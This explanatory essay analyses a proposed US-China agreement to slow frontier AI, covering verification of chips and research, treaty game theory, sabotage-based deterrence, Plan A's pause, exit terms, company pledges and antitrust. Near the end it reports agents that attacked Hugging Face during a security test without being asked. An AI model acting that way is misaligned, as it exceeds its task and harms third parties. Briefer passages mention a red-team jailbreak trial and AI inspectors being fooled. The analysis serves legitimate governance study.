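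Chips that measured their own work would make inspectors' jobs much easier. In one design, a sealed processor next to each AI chip records what the chip does and destroys its secret keys if anyone tries to open it. It could report the total compute used without revealing the model. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop new chips, which would take another 4 years to become widespread. If companies started now, that would happen between 2032 and 2034.

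Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are also the least developed, but argues that they don't have to be tamper-proof. It would be enough for inspectors to detect tampering, as with nuclear seals. This works only if other states can respond in time.

To enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities, inspectors would also need to confirm that the model they test is the one the developer uses. Secure areas inside modern chips could prove this without revealing the model to either side. According to Ansari, though, current versions do not work across several AI chips at once, and large models need many.

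Scher and Thiergart argued that although most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, takes this idea much further. Under its plan, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries, read their internal messages, code and computing records, and question employees. They could then enforce limits that nobody can measure from outside, such as how long AI systems may do research unsupervised or how much a company may improve a model's skills after its main training.

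Inspections would probably work well at known companies, but they would expose almost everything those companies know. The commentary responds that AI companies are so easy to spy on that rivals will get their secrets anyway. This is only partly convincing, because spies get some secrets, late and at some risk, while inspectors would legally see everything at once. The side that is behind would also gain more, since Chinese companies could catch up using what inspectors had learned if the agreement collapsed. While the agreement lasted, though, a lead in training methods would be worth less, since nobody could use the methods to build a stronger model. The American government would accept the plan only if it expected the slowdown to last or feared the race more than it valued its lead.

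### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into monitoring known chips, keeping track of new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less compute. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s or more because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A program that searched satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building.

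The 10,000 figure is a rough estimate from one analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may do better by combining satellites with intercepted communications, informants and financial records. But a government that deliberately hid a site might hide more chips than that, and Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s remain possible. Satellites don't need permission from the country they observe. The main risk to secrecy is for the state that uses them, because showing others the evidence can reveal how its agencies collected it.

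The other way to find hidden sites is through people who know about them. A large data centre needs engineers, electricians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might report it. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues propose cancelling confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and offering asylum to informants and their families. Whistleblowers may bring trade or military secrets with them, so a government could see the programme as paying its citizens to defect. Whistleblowers are also probably more likely to come forward in the United States than in China, so American negotiators would want other checks to compensate.

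### Verifying limits on research

Research leaves less physical evidence than a large training run. Scher cites a finding that developers could have worked out about half of the new methods in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on fewer than 8 H100s. The draft allows unsupervised clusters twice that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth using. The number of people who can do this work is also small, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

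Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on research, in four groups. One group helps uncover secret projects. The others cover known research organisations, monitored chips, and the spread of AI models and knowledge that would make secret research easier. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective against secret projects. Both are available now, as are interviews and signed statements from several employees that no one is doing forbidden work. Lie detectors are also available, but scientists have not shown that they are reliable.

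Scher favours using AI systems at known companies to read the code and report only possible violations. These systems could protect trade secrets better than human inspectors. But inspectors would need proof that the system had checked all the code and that nobody had fooled it, and developing a way to prove this would take more research.

He also wants inspectors to check training runs on monitored chips for new methods. A secret laboratory might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and most large clusters would be monitored. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a training run there, they would have evidence that someone had broken the research ban. They could automate most of this review to limit what they learned about legal work. The review would not help if the laboratory had a hidden cluster large enough to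 train the final model.

Some of these measures would let governments read researchers' files and monitor their computers. Governments could also use those powers against their critics, as Scher acknowledges, and badly drafted rules could stop harmless research. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk.

Automated research makes it harder to check that limits are kept, because a secret project run by AI systems mainly needs chips and a copy of a capable model, rather than rare human experts who might reveal it. Inspectors could monitor what AI systems do on supervised chips, which would raise fewer objections than monitoring human researchers. But they would have to cover nearly all the relevant chips, because a capable model can run on relatively few.

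### Whether better algorithms defeat the limits

The most common objection to compute limits is that they become less effective over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a given model falls about threefold each year, a figure Scher and colleagues also use. At that rate, a model that takes two years to train on 16 H100s today would take eight months after one year and 27 days after three. To keep the same model out of reach, the draft's limit on unsupervised clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. After that, the limit would have to cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues think monitoring those might be impossible and would in any case be wrong.

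Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The 2024 estimate may be too low now that AI systems do part of the research.

The technical body could lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, and that would work for a while. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, in just over four years the ceiling would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²², a level that currently needs no permission. Each reduction would also bring more universities and small companies under the rules and require inspectors to find smaller clusters.

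Koopmanschap and Barten make a better reply. If inspectors track every new chip, the hidden stock cannot grow, and old chips eventually fail. Monitoring known chips also doesn't depend much on the threshold, because inspectors can watch each chip however small the forbidden training run becomes. Still, improving algorithms would more than make up for the failures. If half of the hidden chips broke down within three years, the rest could still do more than 13 times the work that the full stock could do at the start, because algorithms would have improved 27-fold.

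The remaining response is to slow algorithmic progress itself, so Scher and colleagues include a research ban even though they dislike it. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given model would fall by only about 10 percent a year, and the hundredfold drop would take around 42 years instead of four. The ban on large training runs would also slow progress, because researchers could no longer test their ideas at full scale.

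This calculation is optimistic. Progress might not slow in proportion to the drop in research effort, and Scher calls his estimate speculative. It also assumes that people do most of the research. If capable AI systems could do it on hidden chips, a ban on human research would make much less difference. A limit on compute alone would probably be effective for only a few years. Adding a research ban could keep it effective for much longer, but only if governments agreed to the ban before such systems became widely available.

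## Keeping states in an agreement as time passes

A state can break an agreement after signing it. No court or police force can make the United States or China comply, so the agreement lasts only if both continue to prefer restraint. In the one-shot game with two developers, both race unless someone penalises them. If the game is repeated, the loss of future cooperation can serve as the penalty.

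### Repeated play

Suppose two states play that game every three months, with the same payoffs: 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 for a state that races alone. Each holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, then races in every period after that. If discovery takes k periods, a state that cheats gains 1 in each of the first k periods (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later period (2 instead of 3).

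Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Restraint pays if

3 ≥ 4(1 − δᵏ) + 2δᵏ, which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ ½.

δ must be at least 0.50 if discovery takes one period, about 0.84 if it takes four, and about 0.94 if it takes twelve.

Ordinary impatience would rarely make a state cheat. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a payoff takes about 14 years to lose half its value, so inspectors would have plenty of time to discover cheating. But the discount factor δ also has to include the chance that the agreement survives until the next period. If the agreement has a 20 percent chance of collapsing anyway each quarter, δ is at most 0.80, and inspectors have to discover cheating within three quarters. If the chance is 40 percent, they have only one quarter. States that expect the agreement to collapse therefore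 have more reason to cheat, which makes collapse more likely.

A known end date can weaken an agreement long before that date arrives. In the last period, states have no later cooperation to lose, so nothing deters them from cheating. If both states expect to race then regardless, the threat of racing can't deter cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the start. Real governments probably don't reason this far ahead, but they would certainly prepare for the end of a pause if they knew when it was coming.

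The calculation also assumes that a state can still compete when it discovers that its rival has cheated, which is much more doubtful for AI than for battleships.

### Barrett's conditions for a self-enforcing treaty

A state that punishes a violation by going back to racing also hurts itself, so it may prefer to overlook the violation. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett accounts for this temptation in a theory of treaties, arguing that a self-enforcing treaty must be individually rational, collectively rational and fair. It is individually rational if no state can do better by cheating, leaving or staying out, given how the others would respond. It is collectively rational if the parties as a group could not do better by changing it, which rules out punishments that they would all want to cancel when the time came to carry them out. Fairness matters because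 governments may reject a deal they consider illegitimate, even if it would benefit them.

These conditions are hard to meet with many countries. Suppose that ten countries can each spend 2.5 on cutting pollution, and that each country's cut is worth 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten cut, each ends up with 7.5. But a country that left would get 9 without spending anything, because the other nine would still be better off cutting than stopping. Others would leave for the same reason until three remained. If one of those three left, the other two would each be spending 2.5 for a benefit of 2 and would stop, so none of the three leaves. The treaty is then self-enforcing, but it covers only three of the ten countries.

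An agreement between the United States and China largely avoids this problem, because neither would keep to it if the other did not. Other countries could still stay out and build what those two had agreed not to build.

Barrett's best example of a solution is the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911. Hunters from Canada and Japan had been shooting seals at sea, where many of the bodies sank. The United States and Russia, which owned the main breeding islands, gave Canada and Japan each 15 percent of the skins taken on land in return for stopping. The parties also refused to import skins taken at sea, so outsiders had little reason to start hunting. The herd recovered to more than a million, and the treaty held until Japan left in 1941. The Montreal Protocol later combined compensation and trade restrictions in much the same way.

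### Rewards for members and penalties for outsiders

MIRI proposes similar measures for countries that stay outside its draft treaty. Members could use the coalition's data centres for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less of the cost of monitoring. Members would refuse to sell non-members chips or the machines that make them, and would ban imports of non-members' AI services. Without the ban, careless foreign companies could undercut members' companies, which would then lobby their governments to leave the treaty.

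The coalition would also try to stop researchers from moving abroad to continue forbidden work. Members could not fund, host or teach such research anywhere, and a researcher who moved to a non-member country to do it would risk arrest. MIRI proposes paying for former AI developers to move into safer research, so a government that wanted to hire them would have to offer more.

The ban on chip sales is probably the strongest of these measures, because so few companies can make the chips. Import bans would have much less effect on a country that wanted superintelligence for military reasons and had no AI services to sell.

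MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how to treat a country that defies the rules. But North Korea built its bomb despite the sanctions, which makes them a poor precedent for a technology where one successful violation could be catastrophic. Economic sanctions have a modest record. In 1990 Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases since the First World War. The political scientist Robert Pape rechecked the 40 and accepted only 5.

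Sanctions would be harder to use against the United States or China, since they would be running the coalition. They can damage each other's trade, as they did in 2025 with tariffs and limits on exports of chips and rare earths, but each also harms itself by doing so. If either cheated, the main penalty would be the end of the agreement, unless the other was prepared to attack its AI project.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

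In 2025 Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's head of AI, proposed that states deter one another in this way. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI would first secretly interfere with the rival's training runs. If that failed, it would turn to open cyberattacks and eventually to bombing data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not attempt to dominate.

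Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that AI deterrence would work as nuclear deterrence has. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is easy to recognise and trace, while states have no clear line for when AI development becomes dangerous and may not know who sabotaged them. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the deterrence proposal assumes.

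MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that the biggest problem is deciding which AI activity should trigger a response. Hendrycks's main example of a trigger is thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people, but by then it might be too late to respond. Companies could also approach the trigger in steps so small that none would seem to justify an attack. The spread of automated research since 2025 has strengthened this objection.

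Sabotage might only delay a project, because developers monitor training runs closely and can restart from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

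Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND raise a more basic difficulty: a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs 1 and would be worth 20 if it succeeded. Even if sabotage stopped it nine times in ten, its expected value would be 2, twice its cost. To deter a state with that much to gain, a rival would have to threaten more than the project itself, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

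Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states would have reasons to attack one another's projects even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would make this less dangerous. They say deterrence can work without a precise red line, since no rival has taken down the American power grid to find out how the United States would respond. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They think threats would be useful even against a state that continued its project, since it would have to spend heavily on protection.

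These replies make a reasonable case that threats could slow a race, but a less convincing one for doing without an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state cannot make the threat convincingly until it can see what its rival is doing. If an agreement had already put inspectors in data centres, a forbidden training run or the expulsion of inspectors would be a clear violation. MIRI also recommends drawing the line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips.

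A threat to disable AI projects works only while those projects remain vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states would have only missile strikes left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. The ABM Treaty dealt with a similar problem by limiting missile defences, so that each side could still retaliate. An AI agreement could forbid building data centres deep underground, but forbidding good computer security would be much riskier, because it also keeps criminals from stealing models.

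### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Inspections that are fast enough in the first year of a pause may be too slow in the third. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows this with a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

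In a model of a mutual pause, two countries stop making AI more capable but keep adding chips, so compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows only with the square root of compute, so research could go twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and closes the gap in less time. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it began a year in and 5.74 months if it began two years in. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

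Gan then asks what monitoring the countries would pay for. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats and its rival does not find out in time, the cheating country gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival does find out in time, it starts racing again and both get 1.0. Compared with complying, a country gains 0.7 by cheating successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, so the chance of timely discovery must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32 percent, to deter cheating.

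If inspectors detect a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of finding one within a window of w months is 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. A chance of at least 32 percent requires m to be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. The shortest workable window, which Gan calls the critical window, is therefore 27 × 0.383 ÷ 1.5, or 6.89 months.

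| Month of the pause | Catch-up time, months | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from complying (racing pays 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches the critical window at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the assumptions one at a time:

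| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

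Shared safety research helps sustain an agreement because it lowers the chance of a catastrophe while both countries comply, from 10 percent to 6.8 percent in Gan's illustration. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and can afford more monitoring. If the monitoring cost is halved, cooperation holds until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. By then, a country that cheats has too little time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

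Deterring a secret project is much easier than reliably catching it. If countries monitored just enough to make cheating unprofitable, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. To bring that down to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times its whole gain from the agreement. Monitoring that only makes cheating unprofitable would therefore do little to reassure a government that feared an irrational or overconfident rival.

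Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the monitoring cost because there is no good evidence on either. The model has no false alarms, and it gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. But a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI better than human experts in every field. If only being first to build such AI mattered, the leader would have little to fear from the follower's cheating.

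The result also depends on how dangerous racing is. In the simulations behind the model, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let a cheating country get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable until safety research has made racing less deadly. Cooperation can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous, the countries gain so little from pausing that they will pay for hardly any monitoring. Barrett's requirement that punishments be believable is therefore hard to meet when the punishment is resuming a race that could kill everyone.

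Gan's most important omission is the trade-off between transparency and security. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and not the harm from exposed secrets. If that harm also rises in proportion to monitoring, a combined total more than about 74 percent above Gan's figure would rule out cooperation from the first day.

The exact dates therefore mean little, but the reason the window shrinks is convincing. It also suggests a remedy, since an agreement could limit the growth of compute that Gan takes as given. If states stopped adding chips, the catch-up time in the model would stay the same however long the pause lasted, though people would have less computing capacity for using existing AI.

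### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A in July 2026. In it, American leaders make good decisions and other governments behave as they probably would. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A's main recommendation as a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. The two countries reach the agreement in 2029 and jointly raise a ceiling on AI capability. They pause in 2035, at the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, they use AI systems kept in guarded data centres to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

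According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If that forecast is right, an agreement in 2029 would come slightly late.

Under Plan A, the countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, reports that the plan's team expects the countries to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The team thinks a secret project using the rest would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

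A five-year pause is much longer than cooperation lasts in any of Gan's main examples. Extending the model's equations to the end of the fifth year gives a catch-up time of only about one month. For cooperation to hold for five years, monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of what Gan assumes. Plan A would also make the two countries nearly equal by 2035, since they would raise the ceiling together and share the resulting systems, and neither would then have a lead to protect it. Cooperation between equals could hold for 12.4 months if a country needed a lead of 12 months of full-speed progress to dominate the other, but it could not hold at all if a six-month lead were enough.

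The two estimates differ so much partly because they describe different kinds of cheating. In Gan's estimate, the cheater can use its normal research programme, which gains chips every year. Under Plan A, a secret project would have only the few chips inspectors had missed, and joint control of the factories would stop it from getting more. The plan is therefore better protected against secret projects than Gan's dates suggest.

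Plan A is more exposed to a government that expels the inspectors and takes over the data centres on its territory. Everyone would notice at once, but that government would have all the chips it had accumulated during the pause. By the fifth year, its rival might have to restart AI development within weeks. Plan A would be safer if both countries kept teams and data centres ready to restart, although these preparations would also make it easier for either country to break out of the agreement.

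Uneven economic growth could also upset the balance. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. After ten years the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as China's, and China would have good reason to regret the deal. Plan A would therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to zones that both countries could monitor. Other countries would get data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the new wealth.

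The plan treats the agreement as temporary because governments change, hidden projects make progress and better algorithms let smaller machines train dangerous models. It proposes using the time well and finishing within a decade or two. This is sensible if researchers learn how to make superintelligence safe by then. If they don't, the countries will have to decide whether to extend a pause that is getting harder to keep.

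### Lifting the limits

Past treaties offer little guidance on when to lift limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone. None of these treaties set conditions for ending the limits once the treaty had achieved its purpose. Most only covered states that wanted to leave early.

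A compute cap in an AI agreement would deprive people of useful technology if it stayed in place after the danger had passed. Finke therefore looks for conditions for lifting the cap that reflect the real level of risk, that everyone can verify, that leave governments some freedom and that have worked before, but no option does well on all four.

| What would loosen the limits | Main advantage | Main weakness |
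|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute it | It may arrive before AI is safe |
| A period without serious AI incidents | Fairly easy to check | Someone could cause incidents to keep the limits in place |
| Approval by a council of experts | Likely to reflect the real risk | Governments may not accept the council's judgement |
| A joint international AI project | Reduces the rivalry itself | A state whose participation is required can block it |
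| Conditions that the parties write later | The parties can use what they learn during the pause | They may never agree |

Technical tests could make an expert council's decision less subjective, but they are easy to overestimate. Finke describes a trial in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get an AI system to give harmful answers. None found a method that worked on all ten test questions, but when the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A council that had relied on the first result would have loosened the limits too soon.

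Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government eager to race could defeat this plan simply by refusing every proposal and waiting for the agreement to end. If the limits instead continued until the parties agreed to loosen them, a government that benefited from the limits could just as easily refuse. An unhappy party would then probably withdraw.

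The terms of withdrawal are important. Finke would let a party leave after extraordinary events, such as an outsider's attempt to overtake it, with four months' notice, roughly the time taken by the fastest construction of a large AI data centre. About 70 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. MIRI would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to help put its large computing clusters out of use. Even after it left, the remaining parties could act against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

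MIRI's terms would protect the remaining parties much better than Finke's, but Finke's are easier to accept, because a government might refuse to sign an agreement that it could leave only by giving up its chips. In Gan's example, a follower that left after two years and resumed research could overtake a still-paused leader within six months, so the leader would have to use the notice period to prepare its own restart.

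The parties should also avoid lifting the limits all at once. If compute doubled every six months during a five-year pause, developers would have about 1,000 times as much at the end as at the beginning. Ending the pause in one step could produce a sudden jump in capability, which is what the agreement was meant to prevent. Finke expects the cap to rise gradually, and Plan A's moving ceiling works similarly. Smaller steps would give researchers time to test each new generation of systems. Smaller steps would also reduce the temptation to cheat just before a known end date, because a state caught cheating at one step would lose the benefits of all later steps.

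## Whether governments and companies would agree

In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies called for slower development, and the United States and China resumed official talks on AI. By early December companies had begun to carry out one voluntary commitment, but no state had bound itself to slow AI development.

### What the companies asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed in July, warns that automated research could speed up AI development until nobody can understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance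 tools" for pacing AI development.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature can still want the option, which is probably one reason so many people from rival companies signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

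Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

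He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He believes current models are informative enough that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but would take the time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm it.

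| Step in Amodei's plan | Who has to act | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company | Each company by itself | Anthropic and OpenAI have started |
| Companies in democracies adopt common safety standards and limit the rate of progress | The companies, with help from their governments | No common limit |
| Democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments | Above all the United States and China | Talks and a planned channel for reporting incidents |

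The first two steps alone could not gain the companies a year or two. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Estimates put that lead at nine months at most, though it would probably last longer if Chinese companies had less to copy, as in Gan's model. By the end, the United States would have used up its whole lead, so Amodei's plan depends on the third step more than the order of the steps suggests.

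Amodei ranks the possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares the idea to Cold War limits on missiles.

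The comparison with the missile limits is only partly right. Each superpower could still destroy the other under those limits, so a small difference in the number of missiles hardly mattered. But a small difference in how fast AI systems improve themselves could grow into a large one, so each side would have to be confident that the other was slowing down equally. The ban on dangerous uses would be much easier to accept, but it would do almost nothing to restrain competition among developers.

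### How the other companies responded

Several rivals endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing was needed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show they had only wanted regulation that favoured them.

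Sacks's test is inconclusive because a company would praise restraint and keep racing in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In an assurance game, though, it would stop once it was confident that its rivals would too. Berkowitz suggests another motive for the endorsements, which is that the companies wanted to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Members of Congress were demanding action weeks before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI.

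Access for outside evaluators is the main thing the companies have delivered. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it remove confidential information and ask for publication delays. Evaluators inside a company can tell its rivals whether it is keeping a promise to slow down, information that players in an assurance game lack. But these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies negotiated the terms.

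In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published report omits most of the evidence METR considered most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could help other developers speed up, so rivals have to trust METR's judgement. The estimate covers the period up to October, which is too early to show whether the September promises had any effect, but both Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November.

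OpenAI also decided not to sell shares to the public in 2026, which Altman attributed to how much safety work it had to do. This may be the most expensive step any of the companies has taken. It delays raising money this way and spares OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't commit the company to slower research.

### The antitrust obstacle

American companies that agreed among themselves to slow AI development could be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by competitors to delay better products closely resembles an agreement to restrict output. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

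Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. American engineers once had a code of ethics that forbade them to compete on price, and their professional society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law assumes that competition is good for the public. In a 1969 case that is closer to pacing, the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. That agreement would have harmed the public, while pacing is meant to protect it, but a court would still have to decide whether safety can justify a joint delay.

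Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman thinks the companies can begin without one, according to ABC News. They can both be right, because a company can invite evaluators, publish its safety tests or postpone a model on its own, but takes on antitrust risk if it promises competitors to do so. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. That may be hard to prove, because companies can reach the same opinion without making a deal, and the courts let competitors lobby the government together.

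The US government could remove most of the antitrust risk. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, though its answer doesn't stop customers from suing. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements that give participating companies a defence against antitrust claims. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

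Antitrust law is mainly an obstacle to a voluntary slowdown. If Congress passed a law limiting training runs, companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring with one another. An international agreement that each state carried out through its own laws would therefore largely avoid the problem. Companies most need an antitrust exemption before such an agreement, when they are trying to slow down by themselves.

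### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that the talks made no meaningful progress. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks, while the United States concentrated on national security and the risks of AI.

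After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue without giving a date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that the United States made no similar announcement at the time. The first meeting took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Holding the dialogue alongside trade talks gives AI a regular place in negotiations that both governments care about, and also makes it easier for either side to demand concessions on tariffs or chips in return for progress on AI safety.

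Xi visited Washington later that month. Before the visit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official statements, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and China "in" November.

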